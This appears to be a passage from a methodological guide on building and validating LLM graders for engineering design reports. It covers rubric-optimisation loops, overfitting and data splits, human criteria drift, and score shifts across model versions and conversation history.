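2. **Score.** The same model uses the rubric to score about 100 answers and gives a short reason for each score.
3. **Compare.** The program compares the scores with the human marks and counts each type of error, such as a 3 where a person gave a 2.
4. **Diagnose and revise.** A stronger model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the wrong scores and the reasons for them. It groups the errors by cause and revises the instructions, without mentioning the content of the question.
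5. **Accept or reject.** The small model writes a new rubric from the revised instructions and scores a separate validation set. The program keeps the revision only if QWK is higher than the best so far.

The loop then repeats with new answers until there are three rejections in a row or the answers run out. The reasons from the second step help with the diagnosis because they can show whether an error came from the rubric or from how the model applied it.

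Wang and colleagues ran the loop from three different starting instructions for each question. In 27 of the 30 runs, the final instructions had a higher QWK than the starting ones on test answers the loop had never used. The median gain was 31%.

The expert rubrics did worse than no rubric on four of the ten questions. The gap was large on only one of the four, where QWK fell from 0.397 without a rubric to 0.317 with one, and on another it was 0.001. The expert rubrics used phrases such as "a thoughtful and thorough examination of the text", which trained readers can interpret together but a small model cannot. The rubrics from the loop listed specific elements and gave explicit rules for borderline answers.

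On nine of the ten questions, at least one of the three optimised versions had the highest QWK. This comparison favours the loop because it sets the best of three versions, chosen on the test answers, against a single expert rubric. Individually, 21 of the 30 optimised versions beat the expert rubric.

Both clear failures were on a question where graders had to judge how critical a stance the student took. In those runs, the starting instructions were to list key elements and count them, and the loop made the list stricter. In one run, cases where the model gave a 1 and people gave a 0 fell from 51 to 9, but the opposite error rose from 11 to 82. QWK on the test answers fell from 0.525 to 0.480, although the program accepts only revisions that raise QWK on the validation answers. The criterion "justifies the chosen method" is also a matter of degree, so a loop could turn it into a checklist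 of pH, cost and alternatives. A team that made a good case in some other way could then lose marks.

*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (Harada, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler loop, in which the same model scored essays and revised the rubric. In each of ten rounds, the model scored ten essays, reviewed its reasons alongside the human scores, and proposed a new rubric. The program kept the new rubric if QWK rose on 100 validation essays.

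QWK rose by up to 0.47 on one collection of essays and 0.19 on the other. Four of the five models improved on the first collection, but only two did on the second. On the first collection, revising a one-line instruction to rate the content from 1 to 6 raised QWK from 0.17 to 0.48, while the official rubric, unrevised, reached 0.26. On the second, revising the official rubric lowered QWK from 0.58 to 0.56. Harada and colleagues ran the loop three times for each model and starting rubric and kept the best result on the validation set. With up to 30 comparisons on the same 100 essays, some revisions could score higher by chance.

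A single statistic such as QWK can also hide new errors when corrections offset them. A rule that makes a score of 4 harder to get will correctly lower some 4s to 3s, but it may also lower reports that deserved a 4. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICWORLD*, count corrections and new errors separately at each boundary between scores. If an edit corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and makes 2 of 80 right ones wrong, its correction rate is 30% and its degradation rate is 2.5%.

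RubricWorld proposes five small edits to the rubric in each round. A statistical model, trained on the measured effects of earlier edits, predicts what each new one would do, and RubricWorld tests only the most promising. The prediction accounts for the current rubric, because the same edit can help or harm depending on what the rubric already contains. In one example, an edit raised accuracy from 27.4% to 33.6% when it followed one earlier change, but lowered it from 28.6% to 25.4% when it followed a different one.

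The program tests each edit on human-marked answers that no earlier round has used, so the rubric cannot gradually adapt to them. It keeps the edit only if the confidence limits show enough corrections and few new errors. Pu and colleagues compared this rule with two looser ones, using GPT-5-mini to grade school essays:

| Rule for accepting an edit | QWK | Right decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
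| The model predicts a good effect | 0.41 | 14.2% |
| The results look good on separate answers | 0.46 | 7.8% |
| The confidence limits are good enough | 0.45 | 3.2% |

The strict rule reduced QWK by about 0.01 but more than halved the new errors, which is worthwhile for anyone who has to explain to a team why a revised rubric lowered its mark.

RubricWorld had the best result in 20 of 27 comparisons with other methods. On the school essays, it raised GPT-5-mini's exact agreement from 18.2% to 46.7%. The starting point was barely better than random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time on a six-point scale. The rule requires an edit to correct at least 80% of the errors it targets, but the edits that the program chose for testing corrected only 16.2% on average. With that average, at most about one in five could have passed, so it's unclear how a few rounds of editing improved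 the scores so much.

### Transfer to new questions and new rubrics

A grader can do well on new answers to the question it was fitted to and still be overfitted to that question. Wang and colleagues tested this by applying the instructions learned on one question to each of the other nine. The learned instructions worked better on the new question than the unrevised ones in 62–76% of cases, depending on the starting instructions. The median gain was 11–18%.

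But the borrowed instructions matched those learned on the new question itself in only 3% of cases when the loop had started from a single sentence, 16% when it had started from a short paragraph, and 27% when it had started from a detailed five-step procedure. The single sentence left the loop the most freedom, and the resulting instructions were often the best on the original question and the least useful on other questions, even though the loop had to keep the question's content out of them. For a course that sets a new design project every year, a detailed, stable procedure is probably the better starting point.

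A new rubric is a harder test, because the meaning of the scores changes. Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Change*, used 500 argumentative essays by American school students, each with human scores on six critical-thinking rubrics. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four of the rubrics and tested it on the other two, with new essays as well. At test time, the model received the text of the new rubric but had never seen a score based on it. The table shows exact agreement and macro F1, which gives rare and common scores equal weight:

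| Grader | Exact agreement | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, no fine-tuning | 37.2% | 0.222 |
| Llama, fine-tuned on four other rubrics | 39.9% | 0.353 |
| The same, also trained to rate six general traits | 43.6% | 0.403 |
| GPT-5-mini, no fine-tuning | 49.2% | 0.410 |
| GPT-5, no fine-tuning | 53.2% | 0.450 |

Fine-tuning helped the model grade with rubrics it had never seen, mainly because the model began to use the whole scale instead of a few common scores. The traits, such as how clearly an essay connects its evidence to its claim, matter under any of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 had rated them for the training essays, so they required no extra human marking.

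When the training data also included human scores for the test essays on the four old rubrics, macro F1 without the traits rose to 0.431. This setup applies to an instructor regrading old reports under a new rubric, but not to one grading new reports. Without any fine-tuning, GPT-5 did better than all of the fine-tuned versions, and stronger models have appeared since. When a rubric changes often, a strong model with a good prompt is probably a better choice than a small model trained on old marks.

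### A rubric trained to prefer expert writing

Fitting can also go wrong when the target isn't quite what the designer wants. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) wanted a rubric that recognises good scientific writing but had no expert scores to fit it to. They took well-written papers, removed one section, such as the introduction, and had a language model write a replacement of similar length. They assumed the original was better.

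Contrary to that assumption, ordinary LLM judges preferred the model's section in 63.5–84.6% of comparisons, depending on the models involved. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had generated, they preferred it every time. These rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section that restated the whole paper scored higher than one whose author had left things out on purpose.

Li and colleagues then ran a loop like the ones for essays and short answers. An optimiser model repeatedly revised the instructions for writing rubrics, to raise the scores of human-written sections relative to machine-written ones. They used eight papers for tuning and five for validation. On the validation papers, the machine-written sections scored 4.2 points higher before tuning, and the human-written sections scored 2.8 points higher after it. The new rubrics rewarded selection, economy and a clear sense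 of what belongs in the section.

The loop used only the authorship of each section, with no marks for quality, so it could have succeeded by finding tells, meaning any features that give away a machine-written text. Li and colleagues told the optimiser to look for real quality and avoid superficial tells, but it may not have done so.

The best evidence that the rubrics capture something about quality comes from human papers of different standards. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6 sections by 1.39 points when they came from well-written papers, 0.95 when they came from average ones and 0.37 when they came from poor ones. A rubric that only detected human authorship would give all three groups about the same advantage. The rubrics also favoured the human sections when a model from another company did the scoring, though both models could be responding to the same sign of authorship.

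Other results suggest that each rubric mainly captured one model's faults. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to score well on the first set of rubrics, then built a second set around the trained model's remaining faults. On a scale where the human original scores 10, the model's score on the first set rose from 8.1 to 11.0 after training, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. The second set also gave GPT-5.6 a score of 11.5, higher than the human originals. A rubric that measured expert quality in general shouldn't rank GPT-5.6 above the experts just for lacking another model's faults.

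Training on such rubrics can also push writing away from the human style. In a version of the experiment with stories, the trained model's rubric score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Still, in a blind comparison of paper sections, the researchers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. This is some evidence of a real improvement, although the sample was small and the judges were part of the team.

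The loop seems to have learned both some real differences in quality and the habits of particular models. To separate the two, experts could score a mix of human and machine-written sections without knowing who wrote them. A rubric that measures quality should follow the experts' scores within each group, while one that relies on signs of who wrote a section would separate the groups but fail to rank the sections within them.

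The same confusion can arise with design reports. If one experienced team wrote every report marked 5 in a batch, the fitting loop may produce a grader that rewards that team's layout and phrasing as signs of good engineering.

### Tuning, validation and held-out sets

Designers usually guard against overfitting by dividing the marked documents into tuning, validation and held-out sets before starting. The designer reads the grader's errors on the tuning set and uses them to write rules, choose examples or train a model, then uses the validation set to choose between candidate graders. The held-out set is not used until the grader is finished, and only the result on that set is worth reporting. Wang and colleagues used 65% of the answers for tuning, 15% for validation and 20% for the final test.

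Arawjo notes that systems for building LLM judges rarely separate the data used to align a judge from the data used to validate it.

The validation set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because each choice based on it makes the results depend a little more on luck. RubricWorld avoids this by using fresh answers in each round, but that requires many marked answers. With each confidence limit set at 95%, the program would need at least 14 targeted errors to show a correction rate of 80%, even if the edit corrected all of them. It would also need at least 36 right decisions to show that the degradation rate was below 8%, even if the edit made none of them wrong. Five rounds would need at least 70 errors and 180 right decisions at a single score boundary, all from newly marked documents.

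The designer has to split the data by document, not by individual score. If a report's mark for justification is in the tuning set and its mark for calculations is in the held-out set, the designer will have read the report before testing the grader on it. A team's draft and revision belong in the same set for the same reason. To test whether the grader will work on next year's project, the designer should hold out a whole project, not a random selection of reports from every project.

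With few expert marks, no split between fitting and testing works well. If an engineer has marked 60 reports and the designer holds out 20, an observed agreement of 60% on those 20 has a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The other 40 are barely enough to fit a linear rescaling reliably, let alone a rewritten rubric.

Cross-validation uses a small batch more efficiently. The designer divides the reports into five groups, fits the grader on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested once. The study that rescaled scores for medical diagnoses tested its method this way, then fitted the final version to all 330 panel scores. Each round must repeat every step of the fitting, including the choice of prompt. A program can do that, but a designer who has read all 60 reports can't choose a prompt without already knowing the ones in the test group.

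The remaining option is to fit less. With 30 marked reports, the designer can measure the signed error, correct it with a shift if it is large, and compare two or three prompts. Under the same assumptions as before, if every prompt's true agreement rate is 60%, the best of three would appear to agree about 68% of the time, and the best of 20 about 77%. The engineer's next marks should then go into a held-out set. If the designer changes the prompt because of a disappointing result on that set, those reports have become validation data, and the next test needs new ones.

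## Criteria drift: how grading changes the standard

An engineer's new marks are a fair test of the LLM grader only if the engineer still grades by the standard the grader was fitted to. The engineer's standard can change while grading reports, even if nobody edits the rubric. The best-known evidence for this comes from people grading much simpler material than design reports.

### Nine developers and a hundred tweets

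Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) coined the term "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people evaluate a language model's output. All nine had built software with such models. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had been instructed to list up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, describe each name in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to build a set of automatic checks for these lists.

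They used EvalGen, a tool built by the researchers. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as a short program or as a prompt for an LLM grader. Meanwhile, the user marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks. A final screen shows how many bad outputs the checks caught and how many good ones they wrongly failed.

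Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading. They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants required the extracted names to be proper nouns, and at first they marked an output as bad if even one entry wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns.

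Another participant noticed that some outputs copied "#Nike" from a tweet while others wrote "Nike", and wondered whether a name taken from a hashtag was acceptable without the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Of two other participants, one wanted Nike left out altogether and the other wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, a program that looked for the "#" character, which suited only the participant who wanted to keep the name.

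One of the two participants who relaxed the proper-noun rule said twice that they had given a bad mark only to be consistent with earlier marks, not because the output seemed bad. This treats all outputs alike, but it hides the change in standard from anyone looking at the marks. EvalGen would then favour checks that enforce a rule the participant no longer believed in.

At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the checks matched their marks. The ratings ranged from 1 to 6 and averaged 3.8. Shankar and colleagues think the ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their own criteria. EvalGen's design may have added to the uncertainty, since participants gave one mark per output, not one per criterion, and three found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind. Some participants who seemed to change their criteria may have just remembered one they had overlooked.

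### Whether anyone can fix the criteria first

Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged some outputs. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Graders have to interpret written criteria in order to apply them.
2. Grading turns up cases that the rubric's writer did not foresee, and these force graders to choose an interpretation.
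3. The interpretation they choose adapts to the cases they have seen.
4. Therefore, nobody can fully fix the criteria before grading starts.

There is good evidence that open-ended work requires interpretation. *Revolt*, a study of data labelling (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017), notes that comprehensive guidelines are often prohibitively hard to write, even for seemingly simple concepts, and that people interpret incomplete guidelines differently. The hashtag rule, for example, looked clear until someone had to apply it to "Nike".

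Some technical fields have long-settled criteria that leave little to interpret. Sadler (2009) argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that fixed lists of criteria often distort the grading of open-ended work, including project reports, but makes an exception for design tasks whose quality consists entirely of measurable performance, such as whether a solution works, how efficient it is and how well it copes with difficult test cases. Criteria for these tasks need little or no interpretation. The criteria for a design report usually include some that leave almost nothing to interpret, such as "the treated water meets the iron target", and others that leave a lot, such as "justifies the chosen method".

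One objection to the second premise is that the sessions were short, and the surprises might have stopped after another hour of grading. This is partly right, because common problems turn up early, but rare ones keep appearing for a long time. If 10% of reports have a particular problem, an engineer has only a 12% chance of not seeing it in the first 20 reports. If 2% have it, that chance is 67%, and it is still 13% after 100 reports. A rubric that experts have used for years on similar reports should therefore produce fewer surprises than one written for this year's project.

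The outputs were also very simple. A 20-page report should surprise graders more than a list of three names does, which could make their criteria drift more. But the participants were grading someone else's task, which they had first seen only minutes earlier, and they had no professional standard to defend. An engineer who has judged water-treatment designs for twenty years may change their criteria less.

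The third premise has the weakest support, mainly because the study had no comparison group. Participants might have relaxed "all" to "most" after thinking about the criterion for ten minutes, even without seeing any outputs. The small sample is a less serious problem. A few clear cases are enough to show that drift can happen, but not how common it is, since five out of nine is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%.

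Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would eventually settle if people had more time, because the participants had adapted their criteria to the outputs in front of them, and new outputs could prompt new changes. They compare grading with the law, where new cases keep raising questions that existing rules don't answer, and recall a US Supreme Court justice's 1964 remark that he knew obscenity when he saw it.

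This reply depends on the third premise, so it is no stronger than the evidence from those short sessions. The comparison with the law also suggests that criteria may settle over time, since a court that decides a hard case usually writes down its reasons, later courts follow them, and many questions get settled. The evidence supports the conclusion that graders can't work out every detail of an open-ended criterion until they see real work. It doesn't show that criteria never settle, or that writing them down first is a waste of time.

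None of this evidence comes from technical documents, but instructors who grade project reports describe a similar drift. In interviews for *CoGrader*, six university instructors said that they usually skim all the reports, pick a few as benchmarks and then grade each report in detail. As they go, they often change the benchmarks and return to reports they have already graded. They found this time-consuming and found it hard to stay fair when judging qualities such as innovation. The interviews do not show how many marks change when instructors revise their benchmarks.

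### Discovery, a change of mind and accommodation

Suppose the water engineer starts giving a 2 to reports that omit the pH. The engineer may have discovered a standard they already held but had never thought to write down. In that case, the earlier 3s were oversights. One EvalGen participant who graded before choosing criteria described finding rules that the model's instructions didn't contain.

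The engineer may instead have changed their mind. Perhaps they used to consider the pH a minor detail, then read a report in which aeration left 2 mg/L of iron in acidic water. The earlier 3s were correct by the engineer's standard at the time, but the engineer now has a good reason to reject that standard.

Graders can also shift their standards to fit the sample. A strict engineer finds that 25 of the first 30 reports omit the pH and stops taking off marks for it. The omission has come to seem normal, though the engineer has learned nothing new about water chemistry. This kind of shift isn't always a mistake, since a prize for the best report in the class depends on what the rest of the class wrote. But if a criterion is supposed to show whether a design would work, the number of teams that left out the same evidence shouldn't affect the grade.

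Any of these could explain the move from "all" to "most" proper nouns. The participants may have realised that one stray entry had never bothered them, or they may have given up on a standard that the model wasn't meeting. Shankar and colleagues describe the change as fitting the criterion to the model's behaviour, but the study can't rule out the other explanations.

A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), examines whether such changes are real drift or a kind of overfitting, in which people fit their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. The researchers asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such experts' services to write criteria for a language model's answers. The tasks included giving dietary advice to someone with Crohn's disease and giving an algebra student a hint.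 Participants first spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the task alone. They then read three answers by different models and spent about 15 minutes revising or adding criteria. Five language models also wrote criteria before and after seeing the answers.

Some of the new criteria seem to express standards that graders already held. After reading an answer that recommended potentially harmful diets, one dietitian added a criterion that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling. The dietitian probably disapproved of these diets already but hadn't thought to mention them until they came up in an answer.

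Other changes look more like accommodation, because experts, lay users and models all added criteria about features that the answers already had. Neither the dietitians nor the teachers wrote any criteria about visual formatting before reading the answers, but afterwards the dietitians wrote 1.4 on average and the teachers 1.8. One answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then required answers to say "right away" whether a food was ideal. If every model had put its verdict at the end, the dietitian might never have thought of this criterion.

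Szymanski and colleagues explain the pattern as belief updating. People revise their standards when they get new information, and people who see the same information tend to revise them in the same direction.

The dietitians had 12 years of experience on average and the teachers eight, so criteria can drift even among people with professional standards. But the researchers had asked everyone to refine or add criteria after reading the answers, and that request alone would encourage changes. No comparison group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without seeing the answers. The participants also didn't score anything with their criteria, so it's unknown whether the new ones would have changed any marks.

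The language models mostly described what the answers contained and did not add criteria about what was missing. In the algebra task, one teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, while GPT-4o praised a breakdown of the next steps and made it a criterion. The models were from 2024 and had a minimal prompt, and current ones may do better. Still, designers should be careful about asking a model to revise a rubric from a batch of reports, because if none of the reports gives a pH value, the revised rubric may not require one.

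### Telling the explanations apart

Neither study included a test that could separate discovery from accommodation, but a university or testing organisation could run one with its own graders.

Blind regrading shows whether the standard has moved. A few weeks after finishing, the engineer regrades a mix of early and late reports without seeing the old marks. If the differences are only noise, about as many marks should rise as fall. If six early reports fall by a point and none rise, the probability of a split that uneven by chance is about 3%. If six fall and one rises, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 12.5%, so the test needs a fair number of reports. If only the marks of reports that omit the pH have changed, the engineer has probably reinterpreted the criterion rather than become stricter in general.

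To test whether a report's mark depends on when an engineer reads it, one group of engineers marks the reports from first to last and another marks them from last to first. If both groups finish with the same rule about pH and give the same chemical reason for it, accommodation is an unlikely explanation. If each group's standard matches what was normal in the last reports it read, accommodation is more likely. Each group needs several engineers, because two individuals could differ in severity whatever the order.

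A second sample tests for accommodation more directly. One group of graders starts with a batch in which most reports omit the pH, and the other with a batch in which few do. Both groups then mark the same 20 new reports. If graders accommodate to what they see, the group that saw the omission more often will be more lenient about it. If they are discovering a standard they already held, the groups should agree, as long as both have seen the omission at least once.

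None of these tests shows whether the engineer discovered a standard they already held or changed their mind. To check, the engineer could mark a few invented extracts before grading starts, including one without a pH value. If they give that extract a 2, the later 2s follow a standard they already held, whereas a 3 means something changed during grading. The extracts should cover several problems so that the exercise doesn't draw the engineer's attention to the pH.

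### Precedents in data labelling and teaching

Researchers had measured a similar effect in data labelling about a decade before EvalGen. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "concept evolution" to describe how a person's idea of a category, such as travel-related web pages, can change and make their labels inconsistent. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed about 37 labels each.

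For six of the nine, the changes went mostly in one direction, and the imbalance was statistically significant. Random slips would go in both directions about equally often, so this is better evidence of a shifting standard than EvalGen's interviews. It doesn't show whether the standard shifted during the labelling or in the weeks between sessions.

Teachers have long revised their rubrics while grading. *Gradescope* (2017) describes a platform for grading handwritten homework and exams whose main innovation is a "dynamically evolving rubric" for each question. Instructors at 200 institutions had used it to grade more than 10 million pages. According to a University of Dayton article, when an instructor changes a deduction partway through, the platform applies the change to every exam already graded.

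Graders may not notice that they have departed from a written rubric. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while grading two written assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and many didn't use the written criteria at all. Those who did mostly used them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a mark. If an engineer grades this way, asking whether they still follow the rubric won't reveal much, because they can usually find a descriptor that fits the mark they have already chosen.

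### The cost of an unnoticed change

Suppose the engineer marks 60 reports and changes their reading of "justifies the chosen method" after the first 30. Under the new reading, a missing pH value lowers a 3 to a 2, and this affects one report in five. Six of the first 30 marks therefore conflict with the new reading. An LLM grader that applied the new reading perfectly would agree with only 54 of the 60 marks, or 90%.

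| LLM grader | Reports 1–30 | Reports 31–60 | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect under the new reading | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Perfect under the old reading | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The total can't show which grader matches the engineer's current standard, and it may lead the designer to fix the wrong thing. If the designer tunes a grader on the first 30 reports and tests it on the last 30, agreement could fall from 100% to 80%. That drop would look like overfitting, so the designer might search the prompt for a bad rule when the problem is in the engineer's marks. Shuffling the reports before splitting them doesn't solve this, because both sets would then contain a mixture of the two standards.

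The change barely lowers quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). If the marks have a variance of about 1.5, the grader that follows the new reading still has a QWK of about 0.97. The change matters more to the teams, since six of them got a 3 for work that would have earned a 2 a week later.

A real LLM grader also makes its own errors, which hide the pattern in the table. A grader that matched 60% of the marks made under the new reading might match about half of the early marks. With 30 reports in each half, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The engineer's blind regrading is a more sensitive test because it compares two marks for the same report.

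### Keeping the marks and the rubric in step

In pilot grading, the engineer marks a small batch and revises the descriptors before starting on the marks that count, so much of the drift happens when it does little harm. *EvalAssist* (2025) describes a tool that lets users test and refine criteria on a few outputs before applying them to a larger set. One participant in the EvalGen study thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Twenty examples would usually reveal a problem that occurs in 10% of reports but would miss most problems that occur in 2%.

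Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, so that the outputs don't narrow their thinking. This seems to conflict with the experience of some EvalGen participants, who regretted not grading first. But an engineer can do both by writing the criteria from the assignment alone, keeping that version, and comparing it with the version revised during the pilot. If the engineer removed a requirement during the pilot, they should be able to give a better reason than that few teams met it. Szymanski and colleagues haven't yet tested their workflow in practice.

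Sorting difficult cases into groups has better experimental support. In what Kulesza and colleagues call structured labelling, people sort items into "yes" and "no" and create named groups within each category, such as "cat posters" when deciding which pages are about cats. They can later move a whole group at once. In a controlled study, people labelled more consistently this way than with ordinary labelling, and they revised their labels more often. An engineer could similarly tag reports with labels such as "no evidence on site conditions" or "relies on a published study", then choose one treatment for each group. Nobody seems to have tested this on marks for technical reports.

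Once a reading has changed, the rubric needs a new version. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends that people who use LLM judges document the definition of each criterion, how they validated any new ones, and the context in which the criteria were first defined. For the water report, the record could be short:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on site conditions | None | A report with no evidence that its method works under the site's conditions scores at most 2 |
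| Reason for the change | | Aeration can fail in acidic water, and many reports do not give the pH |
| Human marks made under it | Reports 1–30 | Reports 31–60 |
| Worked example of a 3 | The original extract on aeration | The same extract with a pH of 7.4 added |

Recording the version beside each mark lets the designer leave outdated marks out of a test.

The engineer can then update the old marks. Gradescope can change a deduction automatically, but a new reading of a descriptor requires the engineer to reread the reports it could affect, and only those. An LLM can list the early reports that give no evidence on site conditions, and the engineer should also reread a few unlisted ones in case it missed some. If the teams already have their marks, or were told to expect the old standard, it may be fairer to use version 1 for everyone this year and version 2 from next year. Either choice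 gives the designer 60 marks on a single standard.

CoGrader rescores reports against benchmarks that an instructor has chosen and corrected, and its user study is the most relevant test of regrading. Four lecturers or professors and eight doctoral students with teaching experience each graded five project reports from a master's course in data visualisation. Their final scores correlated at 0.90 with the course's original marks. However, a single grader's correlation of 0.90 on five reports has a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.99.

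Participants also produced much of the agreement themselves by changing about 64% of the AI-generated scores and comments on the more subjective criteria. Different graders still disagreed after regrading against benchmarks, and one report that had earned a B− in the course got grades from C to A−. Each participant chose their own benchmarks, so the tool could help them apply a standard consistently, but they didn't all use the same one. Nobody graded the reports without the tool, so the study can't show whether regrading made anyone more consistent.

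Worked examples go out of date along with the marks. Under version 2, the original extract on aeration scores 2. If the prompt still presents it as a 3, the example contradicts the rule. Adding a pH of 7.4 to the extract raises it to a 3 again, because the team now gives some evidence that aeration suits this water, though it still has no test results or cost figures. The original extract can stay in the prompt as an example of a 2, with a new written reason, so that the two versions of the extract form a boundary pair.

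Even with the right rule and examples in the prompt, the designer has to check that the model's scores change to match. The small model tested by Bagaria and colleagues usually gave the same verdict when they reversed the criterion. The designer can score the reports with both versions of the prompt and see whether the affected ones drop from 3 to 2 while the others keep the same score.

It is less clear how often to repeat these steps. *PromptOps* (2026) studies how an unchanged LLM judge gradually loses agreement with people as the cases, or the standard they want it to apply, change. In its experiments, the best time to recalibrate the judge depended on the underlying model and on cost, which is a reason not to use a fixed schedule. For design reports, it makes sense to recalibrate when the rubric is revised, when a new project starts, or when a blind regrading shows that the engineer's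 marks have moved mostly in one direction.

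## Changes in the model, the session and the documents

Recalibrating an LLM grader helps only if its designer knows what has changed. Criteria drift makes the grader's judgments differ from the engineer's, but so do several other changes, and they need different fixes.

| What changed | What moves | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The model version or the prompt | The LLM's scores for old reports | Rescore old reports |
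| Earlier submissions left in the conversation | The LLM's scores, depending on what came before | Rescore the same reports in fresh conversations |
| The kind of document | Agreement on new reports only | Have experts mark some new reports |
| The experts' severity | Human marks for most old reports, in one direction | Blind regrading |
| The experts' criteria | Human marks for the old reports that a new reading affects | Blind regrading |

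Changes to the model, the prompt or the conversation cause grader drift, in which an LLM grader gives the same documents different scores under the same written criteria. Editing the prompt can cause drift as easily as replacing the model. For example, the strict preamble changed the scores on the computer-vision exam.

### A new model version

In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had older and newer models review papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, before the conference announced its decisions. Reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, and a 3 or 4 favours acceptance. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a 3 or 4 to 62% of 183 randomly drawn papers, while Opus 5.5 did so for only 10%. Ninety-five papers fell from a 3 or 4 to a lower rating, and none moved the other way. On 60 papers, the share rated 3 or 4 fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen.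 About 24% of all the conference's initial human reviews gave a 3 or 4.

Telling the models that about 30% of submissions get accepted did not close the gap. Given that rate, Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 92% of a smaller sample and Opus 5.5 favoured accepting 12%. The models almost never used a 1 or a 4, so a one-point shift was enough to turn an acceptance into a rejection.

The two Opus versions agreed more on how papers ranked than on how many to accept. On 57 papers, the percentiles they assigned had a correlation of 0.73, but their acceptance rates differed by 44 points. A conference would therefore see fewer decisions reversed between versions if it accepted each version's top 30% than if it accepted every paper rated 3 or higher. A course that passes every report with a 4 doesn't get this benefit, because its cutoff is a fixed score.

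Part of the shift came from the written criticism. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews and had both versions rate the remaining text. Replacing the older version's criticism with the newer one's lowered the acceptance rate by 35 points for Opus and 51 for Gemini. The newer Opus also listed more than twice as many weaknesses per paper.

Newer models are not always stricter, however. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared neighbouring versions of three open models on short machine-learning proposals and found three different kinds of change:

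- **Qwen** became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. Rescaling can correct most of that average shift.
- **Gemma** became stricter with weak proposals and more lenient with strong ones. Many proposals changed places, which no rescaling of the old scores can reproduce, so the new version has to score them again.
- **Mistral** gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written reasons still differed from one proposal to the next. The only safe response is not to use that version with that prompt.

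*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) also found shifts in both directions when it tested five version changes on school essays. On a 1,000-point scale, the shifts ranged from 133 points harsher to 125 points more lenient. Keeping the old version would avoid such shifts, but providers can withdraw access to a model, as one did during the study. Upgrading doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no significant gain between successive releases of the MiniMax model on tasks that mostly involved comparing answers.

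### Earlier submissions in the conversation

A language model's grading can drift within one afternoon if the model grades every report in the same conversation. *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* tested this on 180 reading reports from a graduate software-engineering course. Each student had summarised and criticised one of seven research papers. Five doctoral students also graded the reports, with one grader per report.

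Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-oss-120b, first graded all the reports three times in separate requests at temperature 0, a setting meant to minimise random variation. The intraclass correlation (ICC) between two Grok runs was at least 0.67, but between GPT runs it was below 0.50, which the study calls poor. Agreement between the two models was also poor, and the differences between their grades were consistently statistically significant.

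Neither model was good at finding weak reports. The human graders had given 29 reports a B or lower. Single runs placed 24–31% of these in the bottom fifth of their rankings, compared with the 20% expected from a random order. Averaging the three GPT runs lowered the figure to 17%.

To test the effect of conversation history, the researchers had Grok grade 50 of the reports under three conditions: separately, in alphabetical order of file name with all previous grading left in the conversation, and in reverse order with the history kept. They averaged three runs per condition. The retained history shifted the scores significantly in both orders (p < 0.001). The ICC between separate and alphabetical grading was only 0.374. This type of ICC ignores a uniform shift, so the history must have changed how the reports scored relative to each other.

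Ordinary inconsistency cannot easily explain a figure as low as 0.374. If single runs have an ICC of 0.67, averages of three runs should have one of about 0.86. With 50 reports, the 95% interval around 0.374 runs from roughly 0.11 to 0.59, which is well below that. Scores were not significantly higher in one order than in the other (p = 0.151), but the ICC between the two orders was only 0.532, so a report's rank also depended on which reports came before it.

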